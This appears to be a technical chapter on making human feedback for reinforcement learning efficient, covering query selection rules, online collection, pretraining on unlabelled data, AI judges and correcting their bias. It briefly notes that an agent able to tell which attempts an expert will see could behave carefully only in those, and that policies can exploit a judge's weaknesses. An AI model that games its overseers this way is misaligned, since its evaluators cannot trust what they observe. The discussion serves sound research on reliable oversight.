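In other cases, the reward model is uncertain about behaviour that is irrelevant to improving the policy. A medical model might occasionally write an answer half in English and half in French. No physician has rated such an answer, so the reward model's score for it is very uncertain, and uncertainty sampling will put it at the top of the list. But the policy almost never writes like this, and nobody wants it to, so a rating would make the reward model more accurate without changing the policy.

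Some irrelevant cases look ordinary. If every policy worth considering opens with the same greeting, the greeting's value can't affect the choice between them, however uncertain that value is.

### A robot hand that asked for ratings

The grasping robot shows how a query rule and a policy search work together. Daniel and colleagues used relative entropy policy search, which fits each new policy to the attempts made with the previous one and gives better attempts more weight. An attempt with predicted rating $R_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{R_i/\eta}$. The search sets $\eta$ to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one below a fixed limit.

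For example, if four grasps score 2, 5, 6 and 7 and the limit is about 0.24, $\eta$ is about 2 and the weights are 4%, 18%, 29% and 49%. A tighter limit would make the weights more equal and the step smaller. Small steps keep the next attempts close to ones for which the expert's ratings are still informative. Because the limit applies to each step, the policy can still move far over many steps, whereas the KL penalty in language-model training usually holds the policy near a fixed reference.

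After each round of attempts, the program decided whether to request ratings:

1. It found the best outcome according to the selection rule, among all those the robot had produced so far, including ones the expert had already rated.
2. If the expert had already rated that outcome, it made no more requests in that round.
3. Otherwise, it compared its uncertainty about the outcome with the noise in the expert's ratings, $\sigma_n$. It requested a rating only if $\sigma/\sigma_n > \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a factor that the designer sets.
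4. To get the rating, the robot repeated the attempt in front of the expert. The program then updated the Gaussian process and returned to step 1.

The program considered only outcomes the robot had already produced, because it could not determine whether a hypothetical pattern of fingertip forces was physically possible.

The threshold prevents the program from requesting ratings to detect differences that the expert's noise would hide. In the Gaussian process example from the previous section, $\sigma/\sigma_n$ is about 0.9 for an outcome the expert had already rated, 2.1 for one at distance $\ell$, and 2.5 for one far from anything rated. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the program would request ratings for the last two, but with $\lambda = 3$ it would never request a rating. The usable range of $\lambda$ therefore depends on how consistent the expert is.

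In the simulated reaching task, performance stayed steady up to $\lambda = 1.3$ and began to degrade at 2. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries but moderately reduced performance. Stopping when the best outcome already had a rating also saved many queries without making the final policy worse. Bayesian optimisation, which predicted ratings directly from the arm's 100 control settings, had not found a good solution after 50 queries.

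For the real hand, the team used probability of improvement with $\lambda = 3$. The robot made 15 attempts in each of ten rounds, or 150 per trial, so the 6, 12 and 27 ratings in the three trials covered 4%, 8% and 18% of the attempts.

In the third trial, a thumb joint broke and performance fell after about 80 attempts. The new grasps produced forces far from any rated outcome, so the uncertainty rose above the threshold and the program requested more ratings, without any input about the broken joint. A fixed schedule would have kept requesting ratings at the same rate, even though the old ratings were no longer useful.

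The threshold could also help predict whether old ratings will work for a new object, as the box ratings did for the pestle. If most outcomes with the new object are close to rated ones, their uncertainty is low and the old ratings may be enough. Even when uncertainty is low, the old ratings can be wrong if the same forces deserve a different rating on the new object, as they might with an egg.

These trials show that a robot can learn to grasp from very few ratings, but not how much choosing which attempts to rate reduced the number needed. Daniel and colleagues did not compare their rule with rating randomly chosen attempts, and much of the reduction may have come from describing a grasp by a few fingertip forces.

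### Asking only what separates the best policies

Lindner and colleagues designed Information Directed Reward Learning to avoid irrelevant questions. In their example, a robot collects food for a person in a small grid with walls. It can make only four moves and doesn't know how much the person likes the cherry, the pear, the apple and the corn. With a method aimed at learning every reward equally well, the robot asks about all four. But only two routes could be best. The robot collects the cherry on both and the pear on neither, so it can choose between them with just two queries, one about the apple and one about the corn.

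The general method writes the value of a policy as a weighted sum of rewards:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_s f_\pi(s)\, r(s)$$

Here $f_\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $r(s)$ is the reward there. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from those that fit the expert's answers so far, and find a good policy for each. These are the candidates for the best policy. (This technique is called Thompson sampling.)
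2. Pick the two candidates for which the difference in value, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer would reduce that uncertainty most.

On the grid, the cherry appears in both sums and cancels out. Suppose the program's uncertainty about each food has a variance of 25 and the foods are independent. The difference between the routes then has a variance of 50. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 25, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to zero. Rating the cherry or the pear instead would leave it at 50. The method also ignores choices between policies of nearly equal value, because it hardly matters which one the robot follows.

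The largest gains came in simulated corridors, where a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. A program that knew the true reward rated short clips. The table gives the regret after 20 queries, which is how far the learned policy fell short of one trained on the true reward:

| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
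| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The two standard rules did no better than random choice. They selected clips for rating from the whole corridor, including stretches the current policy never reached. Information Directed Reward Learning first selected clips near the start, then clips from other parts once the robot had learned to move. Its reward model was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

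Lindner and colleagues designed the corridor tasks themselves because the usual walking tasks were too easy for a Gaussian process. On eight standard tasks with a neural network and 1,400 comparisons, their method learned faster on average but did worse than random choice in a few tasks. In a driving task, it was only slightly better than the standard information-gain rule. The method also needs much more computing because it has to train the candidate policies. One corridor run took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 for the simpler rules. The extra computing could be worthwhile when the answers come from physicians.

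However, a robot that has asked the expert only about the apple and the corn has no information about the pear. If removing a wall puts the pear within reach, the robot has to ask again. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a poor choice when the reward model will be used in other environments.

All these rules depend on the agent having produced behaviour worth asking about. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent plan informative behaviour by adding the model's uncertainty to the predicted reward, much as the upper confidence bound does for queries. The method then ranks pairs of clips from the agent's whole history, giving priority to clips with a high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Once the query budget runs out, the agent stops exploring this way and follows the policy it has learned. In simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program supplying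 the preferences, it needed less experience on average than earlier methods. For language models, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also adds an exploration bonus and adjusts it to the data already collected, whereas most earlier methods apply the same bonus to every task.

### Offline, periodic and online collection

The timing of queries determines which version of the policy the expert judges. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, distinguish three schedules:

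- In *offline* collection, the expert judges only responses from the initial model. The program then trains a reward model on all the judgements and improves the policy with it.
- In *periodic* collection, the program trains a new policy after each large block of judgements, and the expert judges that policy's responses next. In their version, both the reward model and the policy restart from their initial parameters each time and train on all the judgements so far.
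- In *online* collection, the program makes a small update to both models after every small batch of judgements, and the newest policy writes the next responses.

Shorter periods bring periodic collection closer to online collection and generally improve the result, but each period requires another full round of training. The team at Google DeepMind used periods of 25,600 choices. A project that can collect only 20,000 expert judgements would not finish one period of that length, so it would need much shorter periods to gain anything over offline collection.

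Online collection also needs a steady supply of answers. In the earlier example of training in rounds, the 20 part-time experts would take roughly nine hours to fill a batch of 64.

Judging the newest policy pays off because each improvement makes the next batch more informative. Suppose the best kind of medical answer appears once in 1,000 responses from the initial model. A physician has to read about 1,000 responses to see one. If the first round of training makes such answers appear once in 50 responses, the next 1,000 contain about 20. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem about DPO. They measure how well the current policy's responses cover those of the ideal policy with a number $C$, which is larger when coverage is worse. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, the number of comparisons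 grows as follows:

$$\text{on-policy: } C\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{offline, at worst: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.1, the factors that multiply $C$ are 2.3 and 100. For 0.01, they are 4.6 and 10,000. The formulas leave out constants, so they show how fast the advantage grows but not how much a particular project would save.

The theorem assumes that teachers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the policy belongs to a simple mathematical family that includes the ideal policy. Each batch must also exceed a size that depends on $C$, so a project with very few expert judgements per round may lose the guarantee. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on language models, on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version. They also designed a mixed sampling method that needs only two rounds under similar assumptions, which would be much easier to schedule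 around physicians' working hours.

### A tenfold saving on a language model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* combines online collection with careful choice of queries. Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model already trained on example answers. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

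For each prompt in a batch of 64, the current policy wrote 16 responses. These make 120 possible pairs, and the program sent only one of them for judgement. To choose it, the team gave the reward model 100 small additional networks, each of which makes its own prediction. Each prediction includes the output of a random network that never changes and one that learns from the choices. Where there is plenty of data, the learning part can compensate for the random part and the predictions agree. Elsewhere they differ. The program picked the pair for which the predicted probability of the teacher's choice varied most:

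$$(Y_*, Y_*') = \arg\max_{Y,\,Y'} \mathrm{Var}_{Z}\big[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\big]$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two responses, and $Z$ runs over the 100 predictions. All the additional networks together increased the size of the model by well under 5%, because they share its main part.

One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A teacher's choice between the first two would show at most a preference about wording, while a choice between the second pair would show how to classify the comment.

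An earlier study from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), selected responses differently. It got its best results with double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward models at random and shows the teacher the response that each scores highest. The study trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

Each choice in the 2026 system supported several updates. After the reward model had learned from a batch, it scored all 16 responses to each prompt, and the policy trained on the pair that the teacher had judged and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It then trained in a similar way on 64 further prompts about which nobody had made a choice. For a response $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the training signal was

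$$p(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

and a penalty kept the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions.

The small positive number $\epsilon$ was essential. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it collapse, which the team calls "tanking". A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version avoided it, but both gave worse results. If the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning, the signals without $\epsilon$ are +0.3 for $Y$ and −0.3 for $Y'$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, they become +0.35 and −0.25. A likely reason this helps is that lowering a response's probability doesn't determine what replaces it. The probability can move to text that nobody would want, whereas raising the probability of a response from the current policy keeps the policy close to text it already writes.

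The full system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. At an assumed $95 an hour and ten minutes per choice, collecting 180,000 fewer choices would save about $2.85 million. Online collection with random pairs also did much better than offline collection, so the tenfold reduction isn't due to query selection alone. The reduction also depends on the reward model, since the team's best attempt to update the policy directly from choices, without a reward model, gained much less.

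### How far the result carries over

Asghari and colleagues simulated all of those choices with a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. They argue that its preferences are far more complex than the 9-billion-parameter model could represent, so the results are more likely to carry over to people. But the simulation left out delays, fatigue and shifting standards. It also generated choices at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula the learning system assumed, and a physician's mistakes are unlikely to fit that formula as closely.

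The same simulator also scored the final policies by estimating how often a teacher would prefer their responses to the initial model's. Evaluating on new prompts guards against memorised answers, but not against a policy that has learned the simulator's particular weaknesses. If the simulator overrates confident answers, a system that needs fewer choices to learn the simulator's preferences will also pick up this bias sooner, and its win rate will rise.

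The paper's largest claim is that a million choices with this method would match a billion offline. The team estimated this by fitting the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The offline data ended at 200,000 choices, so the estimate extrapolates the curve to 5,000 times that number.

The thousandfold gain at a million choices is very sensitive to the slopes. If 20,000 online choices match 200,000 offline ones and a million match a billion, the number of offline choices grows as roughly the 2.2nd power of the number of online ones. With a power of 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230 instead of 1,000. The tenfold gain at 20,000 choices is a much safer basis for a plan because it comes from measured results, even though the teacher was simulated.

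### When random choice does as well

Other experiments found little benefit from careful selection. In the 2017 ablations, choosing the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection rule in online DPO on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs and made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long.

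Oh and colleagues tested a different rule from DeepMind's. They first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO infers from the policy. A large difference means that the policy already strongly favours one response, so the answer will often confirm what it has learned. DeepMind's rule selects pairs on which the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't settle whether selecting by ensemble disagreement would have helped.

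Random pairs may already be informative when a capable model writes all the responses. That would explain why selection helped more in some of the older robot tasks, where much of the behaviour was repetitive or irrelevant. The 20-fold slowdown matters a great deal when an AI judge supplies the answers, as in these experiments, and less when a physician needs ten minutes for each answer, but even a small delay isn't worthwhile if the method brings no benefit.

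The study also shows that scoring a policy with the judge that trained it can be misleading. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 percentage points. Selecting pairs made such failures rarer for one fragile model, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Training it on random pairs lowered its accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while training it on selected pairs caused no loss. This advantage was much smaller with stronger starting models.

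Whether it helps to choose examples by the model's uncertainty may depend on when they are chosen. *Learn More with Less* (2026) selected training problems for mathematical reasoning, using automatic checks instead of an expert. Common measures of uncertainty did about as well as random choice when all the problems were chosen before training, but better than random choice when they were chosen during training. A measure that compared the model's uncertainty with its actual success did better still. Using 30% of the problems, it came close to the result of training on all of them. Human judgements may behave differently, but the result fits the view that the questions worth asking an expert change as the policy learns.

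### Pairing by tournament and asking when progress stops

When an expert has to rank a fixed set of items, a program can choose pairs the way a Swiss chess tournament does, matching players with similar scores so that few results are easy to predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, used a variant that prefers pairs with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first item wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for one with odds of nine to one.

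They simulated comparisons between 100 items whose true values they knew. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking than theirs. But the rule can't distinguish a pair with too little data from a true tie, like pair X above. It also requires several rounds, because each set of pairs depends on the earlier results. They didn't train a policy in the experiment. Tournament pairing therefore suits a stable collection, such as 100 draft contracts that lawyers will compare repeatedly, better than responses that go out of date with each policy update.

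Another approach is to request help only when learning stalls. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. Their program requested a correction when performance dropped noticeably or failed to improve for a set number of steps. It had to wait between requests and stopped making them when its budget ran out. The arm succeeded 100% of the time with half as many queries as an arm that queried at every step, while an arm without help succeeded 61% of the time.

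But asking at random times worked just as well, with 100% success using 12.6% of the budget, against 13.2% for the progress-aware program. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since help was useful at almost any time. The progress-aware program also needs a trustworthy measure of progress, such as the distance to the cube. For a medical answer, the obvious measure is the reward model's score, but this can keep rising during overoptimisation, so a program that waited for it to fall would ask for help too late.

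### A procedure for choosing queries

The evidence favours judging the current policy's behaviour, and it is less clear about the value of any particular selection rule. A team should therefore start with a simple rule and keep testing it against random choice:

1. Have the newest policy produce several responses or attempts for each situation. Draw the situations from those the agent will really meet, so that rare oddities don't dominate.
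2. Remove pairs that differ only in wording, unless the wording is what the expert is supposed to judge.
3. Train an ensemble of reward models and rank the remaining pairs by how much their predictions disagree. If the agent has only a few plausible policies and computing is cheap, rank the questions by how well they separate those policies.
4. Skip a pair if the disagreement is small compared with the expert's own inconsistency. The repeated items from the pilot give an estimate of that inconsistency.
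5. Limit the number of similar queries in each batch. All the pairs in a batch are chosen before any answer arrives, so without a limit the expert may answer the same question 20 times.
6. Choose a fixed share of the queries, such as 10%, at random.
7. Update the reward model and the policy, then select again with the new versions. Keep part of the budget for the end of training, when the policy may do things that nobody has yet judged.

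Only the random queries give an unbiased estimate of the reward model's accuracy, because the program picked the others for being difficult. If experts make 20,000 judgements over ten rounds and 10% of them are on random queries, each round includes 200 random queries. If the reward model correctly predicts the experts' answers to 75% of those, the team knows its accuracy in that round to within about 6 percentage points.

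Several signs indicate that the selection is failing:

- A reward model trained on random queries predicts new random judgements as well as one trained on the same number of selected queries. The rule then adds cost without benefit.
- Experts call many of the selected pairs equal, skip them, or change their answers when they see them again. The program is probably selecting noise.
- The selected pairs take much longer to judge. A rule that saves half the queries saves no expert time if each one takes twice as long.
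- Most of the queries concern strange responses that the policy rarely gives.
- The ensemble's predictions agree, but the random queries keep revealing errors. All the models may share the same mistake, especially if they are small networks attached to one large model.
- The reward model's score rises while its accuracy on random queries falls, or while the policy gets worse on independent tests. The team should then stop updating the policy and collect new judgements of its current behaviour.

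## Combining expert judgements with cheaper data

Choosing queries carefully makes each judgement more informative. A team can also learn more from each judgement by combining it with data that take none of the expert's time, such as recordings of behaviour nobody has judged or verdicts from an AI judge.

In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a reward for only some of its behaviour but has to do well in all of it. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts to carry a cup of tea and an expert scores 100 of them. The other 9,900 show how the arm and the liquid move, which attempts resemble each other, and what the current policy tends to do, though they contain no information about what the expert wants. A simple learner would discard them, but one that learns from them needs fewer scores to work out what the expert wants. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system was a simple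 case, since its reward model scored the 99% of behaviour that no person had judged.

The program should wait until the attempts have ended before choosing which ones to show the expert. If the agent can tell in advance which attempts the expert will see, it can learn to be careful only in those.

### Pretraining on unlabelled behaviour

Much of what a policy has to learn doesn't depend on what the teacher wants. For example, a walking robot must learn which movements keep it upright, whether the teacher wants it to run or do a flip. It can learn this from recordings before the teacher gives any feedback.

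Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, pretrained simulated robots in this way. From unlabelled recordings, their method learns where each action tends to lead. Let $M(s, a, s')$ measure how often the agent will visit state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The long-run value of the action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

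Suppose one step forward leads to 5 visits to upright states and 1 to a fallen state, while a shift of weight leads to 4 upright visits and no fall. If each upright visit has a reward of 1 and a fall has a reward of −10, the step scores −5 and the shift scores 4. If the teacher cares little about falls and the reward for one is only −0.5, the step scores 4.5 and becomes the better choice. The visits are the same in both cases, so the comparisons only have to determine the rewards. The method compresses the description of the rewards into a few hundred numbers and adjusts them to match the preferred clips and not the rejected ones. It then fine-tunes the pretrained model on the same comparisons.

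With 2,000 comparisons generated by a program, the method averaged 763 out of 1,000 on four tasks for a two-legged robot. It scored 533 without the fine-tuning, and the best of five earlier methods scored 254. On a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%.

The results were weaker on three existing sets of human comparisons for robot manipulation. The method scored much higher on one (89 to 75), about the same on another (71 to 70) and lower on the third (70 to 76). Yang and colleagues think the third data set had too few recordings for good pretraining. The method also failed almost completely when a simulated point had to reach a corner that rarely appeared in the recordings. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of judgements needed only where the unlabelled data cover the behaviour that the task needs.

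### Rescoring stored experience

PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two uses of robot behaviour that the teacher had not judged, and later robotics work adopted both. In one, the robot earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar states before the teacher was asked to judge anything. As a result, the first clips the teacher saw showed varied movement instead of the aimless twitching of an untrained robot.

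PEBBLE also rescored the robot's stored experience every time the reward model changed. Each stored step records the situation, the action, what happened next and the predicted reward. Only the predicted reward goes out of date. Suppose the reward model learned from early comparisons that a tea-carrying robot should be fast, and from later ones that avoiding spills matters more. Without rescoring, thousands of fast, messy attempts would keep their high rewards, and the policy would go on learning from them. The new reward model can rescore them all in moments, without the expert looking at them again.

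Rescoring old data works with *off-policy* learning algorithms, which can learn from actions that earlier versions of the policy took. The policy-gradient methods common in language-model training mostly need fresh responses, so they gain less from stored ones. Rescoring also applies the reward model's current mistakes to all the stored data, so on-policy feedback is still needed.

### Spreading a few judgements to similar behaviour

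A program can also guess the teacher's answers about new clips from the answers about similar ones. If the reward model labels the unjudged pairs itself and is then trained on those labels, its mistakes become entrenched, and a reward model trained on ten answers is often wrong.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured similarity with a separate model already trained on a large collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. This model turns each clip into a list of numbers. The program then looks for the way of matching judged clips with unjudged ones that makes the total difference between matched clips as small as possible. Mathematicians call this problem *optimal transport*.

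For example, suppose the teacher preferred clip A, in which a robot lifts a banana, to clip B, in which the gripper closes beside it. The program has to guess which of two new clips, C and D, the teacher would prefer. Let $\mu_{AC}$ be the share of the total matching that links A to C, and so on. With a single judged pair, the score is

$$S = 4\,(\mu_{AC}\,\mu_{BD} - \mu_{AD}\,\mu_{BC})$$

If C mostly matches A and D mostly matches B, the shares might be 0.4 for these two links and 0.1 for the others. The score is then $4 \times (0.16 - 0.01) = 0.6$, so the program records that the teacher prefers C. With shares of 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.2. The program discards pairs whose score is below a threshold, which the team set between 0.15 and 0.45 depending on the task. If there are more judged pairs, the program combines the evidence from all of them.

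In simulated walking and hopping tasks, training on ten judged pairs alone gave an average score of 65. Using those ten judgements to label thousands of other pairs raised it to 93, about the same as training on the true reward. On manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 31% to 68%. Programs made most of the judgements, but humans made those used to train one of the hopping robots. Its score rose from 37 to 91 with the video-based labels and fell to 9 when the reward model labelled the pairs instead.

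The team also tested the method on a real robot arm, with a person comparing the clips. The arm learned to lift a banana from 5 human comparisons and 2,000 unjudged pairs, and succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. It learned to open a drawer from 10 comparisons and 3,000 unjudged pairs, and succeeded in 7 of 10. Without the spreading, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. An arm that copied the recorded demonstrations lifted the banana in 2 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 4 of 10. Across both tasks, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with spreading and 10 of 20 without it, a lead that would arise by chance about one time in ten even if spreading made no difference.

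The time the method saves depends on the task. For most of the walking and hopping robots, ordinary training needed only 50 to 100 comparisons, a few minutes' work, to match the true reward. It needed around 1,000 for the manipulation tasks.

The video model also has to detect the differences that matter to the expert. It can distinguish a successful attempt to lift a banana from a failed one, but it would be dangerous to apply a physician's approval of one medical answer to another that differs only in the dose.

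### What a fixed budget buys

For language models, the most common substitute for a human judgement is an AI judge's rating. An AI judge can rate thousands of responses an hour, including the policy's latest ones, so the team has up-to-date feedback while it waits for experts.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what the same money buys from people and from AI. They trained three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to hold helpful conversations and summarise Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation.

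The team estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for conversations and 2 cents for summaries. One language model wrote the conversation and two responses. A larger one compared the responses 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided which was preferred. For conversations, $100 therefore bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

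Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. After that the gains levelled off, and more data sometimes made performance worse. One model won 88% of its conversation comparisons at its best budget but only 79% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that extra pairs from a single small generator and a single judge add less and less new information.

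Human data hardly helped at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result on conversations for two of the three models. The team tested no conversation budgets in between, so human data may have become competitive well before $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Small amounts even did harm. One model won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 42% after training on 6,000.

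Splitting the money between human and synthetic data didn't help either. With a budget of $13,000, the team spent 95 to 99% on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. One model won 52 to 56% of its summary comparisons with these mixtures, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. No mixture had a better average than the best single source. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that spending 90% of the money on human data would still leave enough to buy 14 synthetic pairs for every human one.

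These results don't transfer directly to a project that needs experts. At the $15.83 assumed earlier for ten minutes of a specialist's time, 10,000 judgements would cost about $158,000, and $13,000 would buy only 821. The higher price strengthens the case for synthetic data, but the study's human judgements came from crowdworkers and paid annotators, and required no rare knowledge. An AI judge can probably tell a helpful chat reply from an unhelpful one about as well as a crowdworker can, but if it can't spot a wrong dose, collecting more of its judgements won't teach the policy to avoid one.

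The study also used a language model to measure success. On 50 conversation comparisons, this evaluator agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with another 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. The evaluator is therefore a fair substitute for their opinion of everyday conversation. But AI judges share some biases, such as rating long answers too highly. If the judge that labelled the training data shares a bias with the evaluator, the synthetic data will seem better than it is.

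The source of the human data mattered as well. One data set inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. The data set that did best came from annotators who compared assistant responses according to explicit guidelines.

### A small share of human checks

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used people to improve the cheap data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public collections, many of them labelled by language models, then used a two-stage process to look for the ones worth training on.

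In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs, and the team tested its current reward model on them. For every pair the reward model got wrong, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieved fewer when the model was right, and fewest when the model was both right and confident. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs, including those labelled by the AI judges, so people verified at most 2.5% of the 40 million.

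The second stage needed no more human work. The program filtered the remaining pairs with the AI judges and two reward models, one of them trained only on human-verified pairs, and kept 26 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the pairs it kept, outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven tests, even those with 70 billion parameters.

More data alone barely helped. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the team's starting model. In a test of the first round alone, filtering by AI judges without human guidance raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-verified examples gave 0.9 points more than using the judges without them.

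The benefit of human checks also depended on how carefully people worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. They improved it by 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good response to that request should contain, and by 3.2 points when they also followed a strict procedure and could use search engines, run code and consult language models. A few judgements from well-equipped annotators may therefore be a better use of a budget than many quick ones.

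### Why one combination worked and the other did not

In each training mixture, Banerjee and colleagues combined pairs judged by people with different pairs judged by AI. The human judgements did not affect the AI's labels, so any errors in those labels remained. In the Skywork process, each human judgement helped to find, label or filter many other pairs.

The two projects also trained different kinds of model. A reward model only has to learn which response is better, regardless of who wrote them. Banerjee and colleagues' models also learned to write like the preferred responses, so training on a mixture meant imitating two styles at once, which may explain some of the damage.

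AI labels alone produced large gains in one project and practically none in the other, probably because the projects started with different kinds of models. Banerjee and colleagues started with models that had no training in conversation, so almost any sensible examples would have helped. The Skywork team's reward model had already learned from a good set of comparisons, and improving it further required better labels than an unaided AI judge could give. This suggests using an AI judge to bring a policy up to a decent standard and saving the experts for the errors that remain. But the Skywork team didn't measure its results against cost, so we can't tell from its work how much spending on human checking is worthwhile.

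### Correcting a biased judge

An AI judge doesn't have to be unbiased to be useful, as long as experts measure its bias. Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of a very large sample of medical answers. A physician then judges 1,000 of them, picked at random, without seeing the AI's verdicts:

| | Physician approves | Physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 68% | 12% |
| AI rejects | 2% | 18% |

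The AI alone approves 12% and the physician alone approves 2%, so the AI's approval rate is 10 points too high. The corrected rate for the large sample is 70%. In symbols, let $A$ be 1 when the AI approves and 0 when it doesn't, and let $E$ be the same for the expert. With $N$ cases in the large sample and $n$ cases that both have judged, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (A_j - E_j)$$

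Because the large sample is so big, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term. The difference $A - E$ is 1 in 12% of cases, −1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is $0.14 - 0.10^2 = 0.13$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.13/1000} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The physician's 1,000 judgements alone would also give 70%, but with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000} \approx 1.4$ points. To reach 1.1 points without the AI judge, the team would need about 1,600 expert judgements. Using the AI judge saves the team nearly $10,000, because it avoids about 600 extra expert judgements at $15.83 each.

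The correction can also make the estimate worse. If only the AI approved 20% of cases and only the physician approved another 10%, the bias would still be 10 points, but the standard error would be 1.7 points and the team would do better to ignore the AI. The correction's value depends on how often the two disagree about individual cases, so a judge that is predictably too lenient is more useful than one that is right on average but erratic.

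Pooling the expert's labels with the AI's doesn't have the same effect. If the team combines 100,000 AI verdicts with 1,000 from the physician, the overall approval rate is 79.9%, and almost all the bias remains. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing a few human comparisons into training data made up mostly of AI comparisons doesn't generally remove the AI's bias and may even reinforce it.

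Their remedy applies the subtraction to the training loss. Let $L_{\text{AI}}$ be the loss of direct preference optimisation with the AI's labels and $L_{\text{E}}$ the loss with the experts' labels. The corrected loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{large set}) - \big[\,L_{\text{AI}}(\text{expert set}) - L_{\text{E}}(\text{expert set})\,\big]$$

The two terms in the brackets cancel when the AI and the expert agree. When they disagree, the correction pushes the policy away from the AI's choice and towards the expert's. Each loss is an average over its own set, so with 100,000 AI pairs and 1,000 expert pairs, a disagreement in the expert set counts 100 times as much as a pair in the large set. In simple mixing, every pair counts the same. In tests on sentiment in film-review-style text, summaries and short dialogues, Xia and colleagues report results close to those of a model trained entirely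 on human labels.

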